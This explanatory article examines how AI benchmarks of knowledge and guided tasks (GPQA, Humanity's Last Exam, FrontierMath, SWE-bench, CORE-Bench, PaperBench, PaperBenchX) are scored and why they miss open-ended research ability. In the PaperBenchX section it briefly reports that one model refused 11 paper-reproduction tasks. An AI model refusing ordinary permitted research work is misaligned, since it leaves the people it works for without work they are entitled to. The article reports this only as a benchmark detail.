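# AI benchmarks of knowledge and guided tasks, and what they miss about open-ended research

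## Benchmarks, guidance and open-ended research

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Developers use benchmarks to compare a new model with its rivals and predecessors, and researchers use them to track progress. Most of the systems tested are language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply. Many benchmarks now test agents, which are language models that work over many steps using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a web browser.

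Some benchmarks consist of questions with known answers. In others, the agent does a practical job, such as repairing a program or training a small model, but people have already chosen the problem, the data and the measure of success. *Guidance* means every research decision that people make for the agent, before or during the run. A *guided task* is one in which people have fixed the goal and at least one of the question, method, data, starting code or success measure. Researchers make these decisions themselves, and often get them wrong, so a high score on guided tasks doesn't show how well an agent would do without guidance.

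### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark score depends on a task, a harness, a grader and an average. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this works in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each task consists of a real report of a bug or missing feature and the code from before a programmer addressed it. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The grader is a program that runs two sets of tests hidden from the model. One set fails on the old code and passes after a correct fix. The other passes both before and after a correct fix, so it catches changes that break something else. The model gets credit for a problem only if every test passes, and its score is the share of problems it solves.

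Other graders are answer keys, language models and people. Language models and people often use a rubric, a written list of conditions that the work should meet. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of these, 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer, 17.1% on a language model as judge and 13.0% on human ratings. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a run (the full record of what the agent did and wrote) from its outcome (the state of things at the end), and it matters which one the grader checks. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

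Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe a score as depending jointly on five things: the model, the harness, the effort evaluators allow, the sample of problems, and the model's prior exposure to those problems. Leaderboards show only the model and the score. For a score *s* on *n* independent problems, the standard error from sampling alone is roughly √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). A score of 80% on 500 problems therefore has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point lead by itself is weak evidence that one model is better. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

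### Contamination, saturation and construct validity

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or within its reach online. When OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.2 the ID of one SWE-bench Verified problem and a fragment of the description, the model reproduced the original programmer's fix. Keeping the test set private does not fully prevent contamination. Angulo and colleagues describe a set of clinical-genomics questions that stayed private but were based on published case reports, which were in the training data. An agent with a web browser can also come across test material during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of such exposure, from a search result that names the benchmark to a page that contains the answer.

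The inflation varies a lot between benchmarks. According to *BenchChecker* (2026), removing contaminated problems lowers the scores of the ten best entries by up to 11.8% of their original value on SWE-bench Verified, and by up to 55.9% on a related benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench. Within SWE-bench Verified, the drop exceeds 20% on problems rated at one to four hours of work and stays under 10% on shorter ones. Prior exposure therefore helps most on the harder problems, which look most like real work.

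A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap. The result, *R*, gives an index, exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the leaders become indistinguishable. In an invented example, the top five models score between 90% and 92% on 500 questions. The paper uses a wide margin of error, which treats 500 questions as if they were about 22, so *R* is 0.23 and the index is 0.95. If the fifth model scored 70% instead, the index would be 0.02. By this measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed saturation. Leaders can also bunch together at a low score, which the paper calls stagnation, and better models may then spread the scores out again.

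Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its builders say it measures. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems with short answers, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning and is scored by exact match. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for school mathematics but are less comfortable treating it as a measure of "logical reasoning". Sometimes the gap between score and ability is much wider. Ai2's *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* recounts that in 2022, models that earned an A on a standard science exam failed more than 90% of ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory that covers the same material. The exam might offer a list of boiling points to pick from, whereas ScienceWorld gives the agent an unknown substance, a thermometer and a stove. Practical skill did catch up, with leading models reaching the low 80s on ScienceWorld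 by early 2025, but the 2022 exam scores did not show how far behind it was.

### The stages of a research project

A computational research project has roughly seven stages: choose a question, decide what evidence would settle it, get data, build and run the experiment, read the result, change course or stop, and write up. For example, a researcher might decide it is worth asking whether training on computer code makes a language model better at arithmetic. The evidence could come from comparing two models that differ only in whether their training text included code. The researcher would then have to decide what replaces the code in the second model and how large a difference would count. Next, the researcher gets the data and builds and runs the experiment. If the model trained on code scores three points higher, the researcher has to find out whether changing only the random starting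 point of a training run also makes a three-point difference. If it does, the researcher has to choose whether to do more runs, find a better test or ask another question.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that an agent cannot make some of these decisions by "hill-climbing", which means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. Their examples are choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle the question, and recognizing that an approach has failed and it is time to start over.

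In what follows, *open-ended research* means work in which the researcher must also decide what to test, what evidence would settle it and when to change course. The literature is looser with the term:

- Akhtar and colleagues apply it to the form of the answer. A benchmark is open-ended if models write free text instead of, say, picking from a list. An essay question would qualify.
- The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, in *ResearchClawBench* (2026), applies it to scientific reports that no exact match can score, although experts have chosen the question, the data and a weighted rubric.
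- In *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026) it means that there is no fixed endpoint. The agent gets a neutral objective and a set of data, and works out what claim the data support. This is closer to the sense above, but people still pick the topic and supply the data.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts as autonomous any system that selects its own next action within at least one stage of research, so a program that only proposes ideas can qualify. A *verifiable task* is one whose result a program or a fixed answer key can score. A task can be both verifiable and open-ended. For example, a proof assistant can check a proof of an unsolved conjecture even though nobody has told the agent how to find one.

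### Who makes each decision

The table compares four kinds of test. Its last column is based on the *shadow evaluations* of Kirgis and colleagues, in which an agent works on an unpublished paper's research question and the paper's authors grade the result.

| Decision | Knowledge question | Reproduction of a published result | Improving a given score | Whole project (shadow evaluation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
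| Choose the question | People | People | People | People |
| Decide what evidence would settle it | People, through the answer key | People, through the published study | People, through the metric | Agent |
| Get data | Does not arise | Usually people | Usually people | Agent |
| Build and run | Does not arise | Agent, sometimes with the original code | Agent, including the choice of method | Agent |
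| Read the result | Does not arise | Mostly people: the target findings already exist | Mostly the scoring program | Agent |
| Change course or stop | Does not arise | Agent, within the published method | Agent, within the metric and time limit | Agent, within budgets that people set |
| Write up | A short answer | Results, sometimes with a report | A program or trained model | Agent, as a full paper |
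| Grade the work | Answer key | Program or rubric | Program | People who know the question well |

The columns are general types, and individual benchmarks fall between them. The reproduction benchmark CORE-Bench gives the agent a paper's code and data, while PaperBench requires it to implement the paper's methods. Tasks where the agent must improve a score give it real freedom over method, so they test part of experimental design, but they don't test whether the metric was the right thing to improve. Even in the last column, people made the first decision by writing the agent's research question, though they did not hint at promising paths.

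### The argument as a product of probabilities

If a project succeeds only when each of its main steps succeeds, the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(good question) × P(sound design, given the question) × P(execution, given the design) × P(correct reading, given the results)

Each factor assumes that the earlier steps went well. "Execution" covers getting the data, building the experiment and running it. There is no separate factor for changing course or writing up.

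The following numbers are invented. Suppose an agent picks a question worth answering 30% of the time, finds a sound design for such a question half the time, carries out a sound design 90% of the time, and reads the results correctly 60% of the time. Then

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.081

or about one project in twelve. A benchmark of execution alone reports 0.9 for the same agent.

The product can never exceed its smallest factor, here 0.3. Perfect execution would raise the result only from 0.081 to 0.09, whereas doubling the rate of good questions would double it to 0.162. Scores on a benchmark that measures execution can therefore rise steadily while the chance of completing a project barely changes. Guidance can raise the success rate much more, because each decision that people make well for the agent sets a factor to about 1. If people give this agent a good question and a sound design,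 it succeeds 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time. If people or a scoring program also read the results, it succeeds 90% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that the factors do differ this much. In *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH*, four coding agents earned about 35 of 45 points for evidence that a reader could audit, but only about 2 of 15 for testing controls, the comparisons that rule out other explanations. These are rubric points from a language-model judge, not probabilities, and all four agents ran on the same underlying model. The scores therefore support the general pattern but not any particular number. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders separately measure each component of any ability that has several, which would replace the invented figures with estimates.

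### Where the argument is weak

The formula treats a project as a single pass, but a researcher who notices that a question is unproductive can pick another, and agents work fast enough to make many attempts. With *k* independent attempts at a step that succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Three attempts each at the question and the design would raise their probabilities of success to about 0.66 and 0.88, and the whole product from 0.081 to about 0.31.

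But it only applies if the agent recognizes failure and its new attempts differ from the old ones. In one of the shadow evaluations, the agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours and never revised its approach in the remaining 110 hours, although its own automated reviews kept returning rejections. Kirgis and colleagues add that their setup demanded a paper and gave the agent no option to abstain, which may have pushed it towards writing up a negative result. The trial covered only two papers, so it gives reason to doubt that agents retry well but doesn't measure how often they do. Retrying is also risky when the agent reads results poorly, since one of the many attempts may look like a success by chance. Ding and colleagues list selecting results after the fact from many attempts as one reason to distrust a machine-written paper.

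Another weakness is that the 0.9 comes from questions that people chose because they were workable. For *ResearchClawBench*, experts screened papers for clear questions and accessible data. *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* included a study only after at least two of its main results had been re-derived from the data that the agent would receive. An agent's own question comes with no such assurance, because the data may not exist or may contain no effect to find. Execution could then fall well below 0.9, or it could rise if the agent learned to pick questions that suit its skills, and a benchmark score does not show which would happen.

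The invented 0.081 also lacks a human baseline. People abandon projects and misread results too, so a low product alone would be evidence that research is hard rather than that AI is especially bad at it. The whole product is not always the right measure either. If most useful work in a field consists of improving known metrics, people can keep supplying the questions and designs, and the relevant figure is 0.54 or even 0.9. Kirgis and colleagues write that they do not know how much of frontier AI development consists of such work.

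## Tests of knowledge with a known answer

In a knowledge benchmark, people make every research decision before the model starts. They pick each question, check that it has an answer and record that answer in a key, and the model only has to match the key. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the best-known examples, were designed to exclude questions that a web search or an existing model could answer.

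### GPQA and guessing

Rein and colleagues released GPQA, the "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A" benchmark, in November 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognized in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent over 30 minutes on average.

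Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if two independent specialists both answered it correctly and most of the non-specialists got it wrong. The specialists' agreement is decent evidence that the answer key is right, and the non-specialists' failure suggests that a quick search doesn't help. But the 65% accuracy reported for specialists comes from the full set. On Diamond, those two specialists were right every time, because questions they missed were excluded. A model's score of 80% on Diamond therefore doesn't show that it outperforms specialists.

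With four options, random guessing earns 25%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39%, so *k* was 0.14/0.75, or about 19%. The same correction turns the non-specialists' 34% into 12%. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all four options. A model that could always rule out two wrong options and then guessed between the other two would score 50%, so *k* would be a third, although the model knew none of the answers outright.

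The best scores on GPQA Diamond have since passed 90%, as Abram notes in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026). At that level, the standard error on its 198 questions is about two percentage points, so the test can barely distinguish the leading models. The testing company Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy evaluation in *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

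### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organization, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because models were scoring above 90% on older tests. Nearly 1,000 people wrote questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The rules required a question to be precise, unambiguous, solvable and hard to look up, and they prohibited open-ended questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe how they narrowed down the submissions:

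1. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, tried each question. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed. On a multiple-choice question one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.
2. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees commented on each question, and the contributor revised it.
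3. Organizers and expert reviewers approved the best of the revised questions.
4. After the release, the organizers invited error reports, recruited students to solve a sample in full, and removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search. The final public set has 2,500 questions.

About three quarters of the questions require a short exact answer. One ecology question describes a small oval bone in the tail muscles of hummingbirds and asks how many paired tendons it supports. A model can hardly work out the number without having read about the anatomy.

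The other quarter are multiple-choice questions with at least five options. One in computer science imagines, in effect, two tokens on neighboring points of a network. At each step, one of the tokens jumps to a random neighbor of the other token. The question is for which class of networks this process always ends up visiting every placement of the tokens equally often. The options are:

- non-bipartite regular networks
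- connected cubic networks
- all connected networks
- connected non-bipartite networks
- connected bipartite networks

A network is bipartite if its points can be split into two groups so that every link runs between the groups. A network is regular if every point has the same number of links, and cubic if that number is three.

A model can work this one out. Each jump is as likely as its reverse, so once all placements are equally likely, they stay that way. No other long-run outcome is possible if the tokens can get from any placement to any other. They can't if the network is in separate pieces, or if it is bipartite, because each token then stays in its own group. The correct option is therefore the connected non-bipartite networks.

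Another language model, o3-mini, scores each answer. It is instructed to check only whether the answer matches the key, allowing for equivalent forms such as a fraction and a decimal. In the network example, a model could find one bad network in each of the other four classes and pick the remaining option without noticing that jumps and their reverses are equally likely. It would get the same credit as a model that proved the result.

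At launch in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, while o3-mini, tested only on the questions without images, scored 13.4%. These scores are a poor measure of how much the models knew, because the first step had removed questions that GPT-4o and o1 could answer. Phan and colleagues say the scores were low partly because of this design, and above zero because of randomness in the models' answers. They also asked each model how confident it was, and the models typically reported high confidence in wrong answers.

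Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) by the end of 2025. On Artificial Analysis' HLE leaderboard, Claude Fable 5, with an older Claude model as a fallback, has the highest score at 55.5%, and Claude Opus 5 has 54.9%. With 2,500 questions, the standard error of each score is about one point, so the two scores are too close to separate. Artificial Analysis has also moved the original HLE to its legacy list. Its main index now uses HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions.

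That split is useful because the hummingbird and network questions test quite different things, which a single score averages together. A single score also doesn't show how reliable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave models 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on repeated tries and on close variants of the same prompt. Reliability matters more in a project than in an exam. If an agent had a 97% chance of getting each of 20 independent steps right and couldn't correct mistakes, it would finish a project without an error only about 54% of the time.

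### FrontierMath and long derivations

Some of these tests require more than recall. The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, while Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run calculations in Python before it submits an answer.

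Even so, each problem has one answer that somebody fixed in advance. A much easier problem shows what this means for the grading. It comes from Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, a newer set of mathematics problems. A polynomial *f* satisfies

*f*(*x* + 1) = 2*f*(*x*) − 5*x* and *f*(*f*(*x*)) = 25*x* + 30

and the task is to find *f*(1). If *f* had degree two or more, the first equation would require its leading coefficient to equal twice itself, which is impossible. So *f*(*x*) = *ax* + *b*. Substituting this into the first equation gives *a* = 2*a* − 5 and *a* + *b* = 2*b*, hence *a* = *b* = 5 and *f*(1) = 10. The second equation then holds as well. A solver who just assumes that *f* is linear also gets 10, and skips the one step that needs an idea.

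A fixed answer also gives the model information that a researcher lacks. The model knows that the problem has a solution and that somebody has already found it by existing methods. FrontierMath's prompt even states what type of answer to submit. A mathematician who works on an open conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, or whether anyone could prove it with the tools that exist. (Another Epoch set, FrontierMath Erdős, uses unsolved problems instead.)

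The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its July 2025 launch. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a corrected version, according to Digital Applied's company blog post *FrontierMath v2* (2026), leaving later models little room to improve. Long derivations towards a fixed answer are therefore no longer an obvious weakness of the best models, at least in mathematics. People who think AI still can't do research on its own need another explanation, such as difficulty choosing the question or recognizing a dead end.

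### Wrong answer keys and contamination

Part of the rise in Tier 4 scores could be an artifact of changes to the answer key. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the final figure at 42%. The June 12 update corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, leaving 338 problems in total, 43 of them in Tier 4.

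Of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, 19 were faulty. If each fault made the stored answer wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 62%. Correcting the problems raised scores, as Digital Applied reports, but left the ranking of models broadly intact. The correction also can't explain most of the rise in scores since launch. A launch score of 5% is two or three problems out of 50. Even if all of those were among the 31 problems that Epoch left unchanged, the score on those 31 would have been under 10%.

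Answer keys for tests this hard often contain errors, because few people can check the answers. HLE's reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. In a later audit of 200 questions, Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4%. On a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. In a 2025 analysis cited by Son and colleagues, researchers at FutureHouse judged about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. The estimate evidently depends a lot on who has to disagree with the key and whether the question's writer can reply.

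Disagreement doesn't prove that a key is wrong, but if all of the disputed 15.4% were wrong, a solver who was always right would score about 85% on HLE. In that case, a score well above 85% would be a warning sign, because the model would have to give the same wrong answers as the key, which is easiest if it has seen them. The best scores are still far below that. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page describes a replacement, HLE-Rolling, for when models reach this "noise ceiling". Its September 17, 2026 version includes corrections from the past year and replaces some easy questions with harder ones.

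Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. Abram notes that a paper's content also spreads through lecture slides, transcripts of talks and Reddit posts, so keeping the paper itself out of the training data and out of reach during the test doesn't always prevent contamination. For HLE, Phan and colleagues looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, and removed those that they could easily find online. Scores barely changed, so easy lookup was probably not raising them. This check doesn't cover contamination through training data, and the questions have been public since 2025. The organizers hold back a private set to check for that.

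Epoch keeps the FrontierMath problems unpublished, which limits contamination but also means fewer outsiders could have spotted the errors. Using unsolved problems would avoid leaked answers altogether, but Abram points out that there would be no answer key to grade against. He suggests problems that are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to verify.

### Questions from research projects

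Another response is to keep the answer key and change where the questions come from. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from research projects that interested specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. They broke the projects down into 43 "scenarios", pieces of work that recur across projects, and wrote or collected 1,125 questions about them. For example, two of the scenarios in a project to find new ways of making the malaria drug artemisinin are predicting the product of a reaction and working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum.

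GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond. On the new questions, it scored 0.69 in biology, 0.60 in chemistry, 0.75 in materials science and 0.60 in physics. Within chemistry, it scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a molecule to the ingredients for making it) but only 0.23 on NMR spectra. A chemist who saw only the chemistry average would not know which of these tasks to trust it with.

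Song and colleagues conclude that doing well on standard exam questions doesn't guarantee the kind of reasoning that discovery requires. But the new questions may simply be harder, and a harder set of trivia questions would also lower GPT-5's score without showing anything about research. Song and colleagues describe one scenario, inferring certain electronic properties of a metal compound from its structure alone, as effectively intractable for human experts without tools. Question format also affects the comparison. Correcting for guessing lowers the 0.86 on GPQA Diamond to about 0.81, while the new set includes short-answer questions, where guessing rarely works. A human score on the same questions would help to separate their difficulty from their relevance to research.

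I therefore put little weight on the gap itself.

 Better evidence comes from a second part of the study, in which models took part in eight projects. In each one, a model proposed candidates, a simulator or other program evaluated them, and a fixed rule kept the promising ones for the next round. If the questions were merely harder, the models should still have done best on the projects whose scenarios they had mastered. Often they did, but there were striking exceptions:

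- No model did well on the questions about transition-metal compounds. Yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the best of 1.37 million such compounds, by the project's measure, within 100 proposals.
- The leading models did well on questions about retrosynthesis. But when they had to plan a whole route of several reactions, they often proposed invalid molecules or reactions, and they failed to beat traditional software. The best of them was GPT-4o, an older model.

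So question scores can overstate or understate how well a model does on a project, even when the questions come from that project. The evidence is limited to eight projects, a few models and one search strategy. People had also fixed the candidates, the evaluation and the selection rule in advance, and feedback from the simulator may have made up for what the models didn't know about metal compounds.

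Song and colleagues also suggest that progress on such questions is leveling off, since giving GPT-5 more time to reason barely helped in most fields. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because on the 86 hardest questions, the more expensive GPT-5 Pro correctly answered nine that every other model got wrong. None of these models is newer than 2025, and given what happened on FrontierMath, the scores may already be out of date.

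### Problems with no valid answer

*Soohak* includes 99 flawed problems that have no valid answer, alongside 340 "Challenge" problems, mostly at graduate level or close to research. Challenge problems often took a day or more to write. Some writers drew on reasoning that specialists know but nobody has published as a theorem. Others combined several specialized papers, because problems based on a single paper had become less effective as models got better at search. Son and colleagues infer that the models' weaknesses depend heavily on which mathematics is in accessible papers. If so, recall and reasoning are hard to separate even on these problems, since a long derivation gets easier once the key technique is in the training data.

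Gemini 3 Pro did best on the Challenge problems with 30.4%, followed by GPT-5 with 26.4%. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was Kimi 2.5 with 13.9%. Part of that gap arises because most of the problems entered the set only if several large open-weight models had failed them, and no such filter applied to Gemini or GPT-5.

Five teams of five people also tried 79 of the problems, 30 of them from the Challenge set, with 4.5 hours and any tools except AI. Together the teams solved 50.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 60.8%. The team of researchers with PhDs scored lower than the best undergraduate teams, whose members had trained for mathematics olympiads. Son and colleagues attribute this to the format, because a short time limit and a wide range of topics favor contest skills over deep knowledge of one area. The researchers' lower score makes it hard to treat the test as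 a measure of research ability.

The 99 flawed problems come from submissions that the reviewers rejected for containing a contradiction, lacking an assumption or having no unique answer. A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw, so giving an answer or declining without a mathematical reason counts as wrong. Averaged over three tries, the highest score was 49.5%, from the open-weight model GLM-5. GPT-5 got 43.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 got 26.6%.

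Scores rise if a model gets credit for noticing the flaw in any one of its three tries. GLM-5 then reaches 73.7%, or 73 of the 99 problems. If every flaw had been equally easy to notice, three independent tries with a 49.5% chance each would have caught about 87%. GLM-5 therefore caught some flaws reliably and missed 26 in all three tries. Running a model several times helps, but someone still has to decide which of the conflicting responses to believe.

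Difficulty alone is a weaker explanation here, because more computation helped on difficult problems but not on flawed ones. When GPT-OSS-120B, another open-weight model, was given more reasoning effort and a higher output limit, its success rate within three tries rose from 18.5% to 29.7% on the Challenge problems. On the flawed problems, it fell from 60.6% to 55.6%, a difference of five problems that could be noise. Noticing that a question is flawed seems to be a partly separate skill, and an agent that picks its own research questions would need it constantly.

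A more charitable explanation is that exam questions normally have answers, so a model may reasonably assume that a strange-looking problem is sound and try to solve it. A warning that some problems are flawed might well raise the scores, but it would also be a form of guidance. Abram makes the same point about checking papers. He notes that an agent that knows a paper contains an error can search for something certain to be there, whereas an agent asked to review the paper must judge whether to flag anything at all. He considers the review far more realistic and far harder.

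## Reproduction and coding tasks with detailed instructions

Coding and reproduction benchmarks require an agent to produce a working program or an experiment that someone else can rerun, not just an answer. The agent has to install software, find its own mistakes and often work for hours. People still choose the problem and know in advance what a correct result looks like. The other help they provide varies a lot between benchmarks. Several teams have run the same tasks with more and with less help, which gives a rough idea of how much the help affects performance.

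### SWE-bench: fixing a described bug

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of the coding benchmark SWE-bench. In both, the agent gets a bug report or feature request with the old code, and hidden tests check its fix. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original set of 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verified subset. Gains beyond that are hard to interpret, because OpenAI's audit of the subset found faulty tests and memorized fixes.

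Much of the help comes from the bug report itself, because someone has already noticed the program's behavior, decided it was a fault, and written it down. Mistakes in research often come without such a report. For example, if some of a model's test examples are also in its training data, the program runs without errors and the only sign of the mistake is a high score.

### CORE-Bench: rerunning published code

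Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built CORE-Bench from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent receives a "capsule" with the code and data released with a paper, and instructions that name the analyses to run. It writes the requested results to a file, and a program checks them against earlier successful runs, allowing for code whose numbers vary slightly between runs. The agent passes a task only if every answer is right. People had already reproduced the results in every capsule, so the agent never has to work out whether a failure comes from its own mistake or from a problem with the paper.

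When CORE-Bench launched, the best agent, which used GPT-4o, solved 21% of tasks at the hardest level. By December 2025, Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, was ready to retire the benchmark. Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, had run Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model did far better there than in the maintainers' harness, especially after the maintainers corrected a few grading errors by hand. With Claude Code, the maintainers' results page lists 78% for Opus 4.5, 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 42% for the older Opus 4.1.

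Both the model and the harness affect the score. *ASTABENCH* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 in two general-purpose harnesses on the 37 hard CORE-Bench tasks that don't need a graphics processor. GPT-5 solved 17 in a simple loop that alternates between reasoning and using tools, and 5 in a harness where it had to express every action as code. People who choose a harness after seeing such results are also helping the agent, although this help wouldn't count as guidance on a leaderboard.

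"Solved" here means that an agent can rerun working code and read off the results. Agents do less well when they have to rebuild the analysis. In *BixBench3* (2026), agents start from the raw data of 20 published computational-biology studies and try to recreate 138 of their data files. The best of 13 models reproduced 48% of the files closely enough to preserve their main biological meaning. That percentage doesn't show how many studies the model finished, since it could have reproduced about half the studies completely or about half of each one.

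### PaperBench: rebuilding experiments from a paper

For PaperBench, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) chose 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference and wrote rubrics with the help of the papers' authors. The agent gets a paper and some clarifications, and may search the web but not use the authors' code. It has to write all the code itself, including a script that runs the experiments. The graders run the script on a fresh machine, and a language model checks the work against the rubric.

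The rubric is a tree in which each major result of the paper branches into smaller requirements. The smallest, called leaves, either pass or fail. Each of the 8,316 leaves across the 20 papers covers whether the code is correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. Every requirement has a weight relative to the others under the same parent, and a parent's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

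Here is an invented example with two headings. The main experiment has weight 2 and a robustness check has weight 1.

| Heading | Leaf | Weight within heading | Share of total score | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | Code implements the new training method | 2 | 1/3 | Yes |
| Main experiment | Training runs on both datasets | 1 | 1/6 | Yes |
| Main experiment | New method beats the old one by about the reported margin | 1 | 1/6 | No |
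| Robustness check | Code implements three variants | 1 | 1/9 | Yes |
| Robustness check | All three variants run | 1 | 1/9 | No |
| Robustness check | Variants rank in the reported order | 1 | 1/9 | No |

The main experiment scores (2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75 and the robustness check scores 1/3. The total is

(2 × 0.75 + 1 × 1/3)/3 ≈ 0.61

The agent scores 61% without reproducing either of the paper's findings. The same work scores 100% on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that counts only the leaves about code.

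At launch in April 2025, the best agent on the full benchmark used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, machine-learning PhDs who spent up to 48 hours per paper scored 41.4%, taking the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. On the Code-Dev variant, o1 scored 43.4%. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) write in *ARE-bench* that the developer of Qwen3.8-Max now reports 93.0% on Code-Dev. They point out that Code-Dev doesn't check whether the code runs or whether the results match, so the 93.0% is not comparable with the PhDs' 41.4%.

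### What the 13.98% on PaperBenchX counts

PaperBenchX, released in October 2026 by the company UniPat AI, extends the idea to other sciences. It has 93 tasks in fields including antenna design, photonics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. Press coverage focused on a replication rate of 13.98%, which is a real result but easy to misread. Huang's (2026) article *Reproducing papers, 10 models all crash* rounds it to 14%.

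Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPERBENCHX*, describe the procedure. The agent receives a paper, the specialist software used in the field, and a specification of which experiment to reproduce, under what conditions, and what evidence to deliver. It returns a package that can run the whole experiment. The graders delete all the agent's outputs, rerun the package from scratch without internet access, and score only what the rerun produces. The score is

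*R* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*

where *sᵢ* is the score from 0 to 1 on requirement *i*, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. A task counts as fully reproduced if *R* is above 0.9.

The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness, earned more than 90% of the available credit on 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%). Each task covers one key experiment from a paper. Experts had already reproduced every target result with a reference workflow, so the agent's failures are not evidence against the papers' claims.

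GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks, but its average score was 59.08%. For 22 tasks (24%), at least one of the ten configurations achieved a full reproduction, which leaves 71 that none fully reproduced (Huang's article gives 70). Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1, which fully reproduced 12 tasks, means very little because the standard error on 13 out of 93 is about 3.6 percentage points. Fable 5.1 also refused 11 tasks, and its score on those comes from Claude Opus 5, which was used as a fallback.

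Wu and colleagues divide the requirements into modeling (setting up the right experiment), execution (running it properly) and validation (analyzing the output and showing that it supports the claim). Across all ten configurations, the average scores were 63% for modeling, 62% for execution and 43% for validation. Comparing these with the overall average suggests that validation carries very roughly two thirds of the weight. If so, an agent with full marks on everything else would still need about 85% on validation to pass. The low pass rate therefore reflects weak validation more than general incompetence. Of 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both modeling and execution, only 53 passed.

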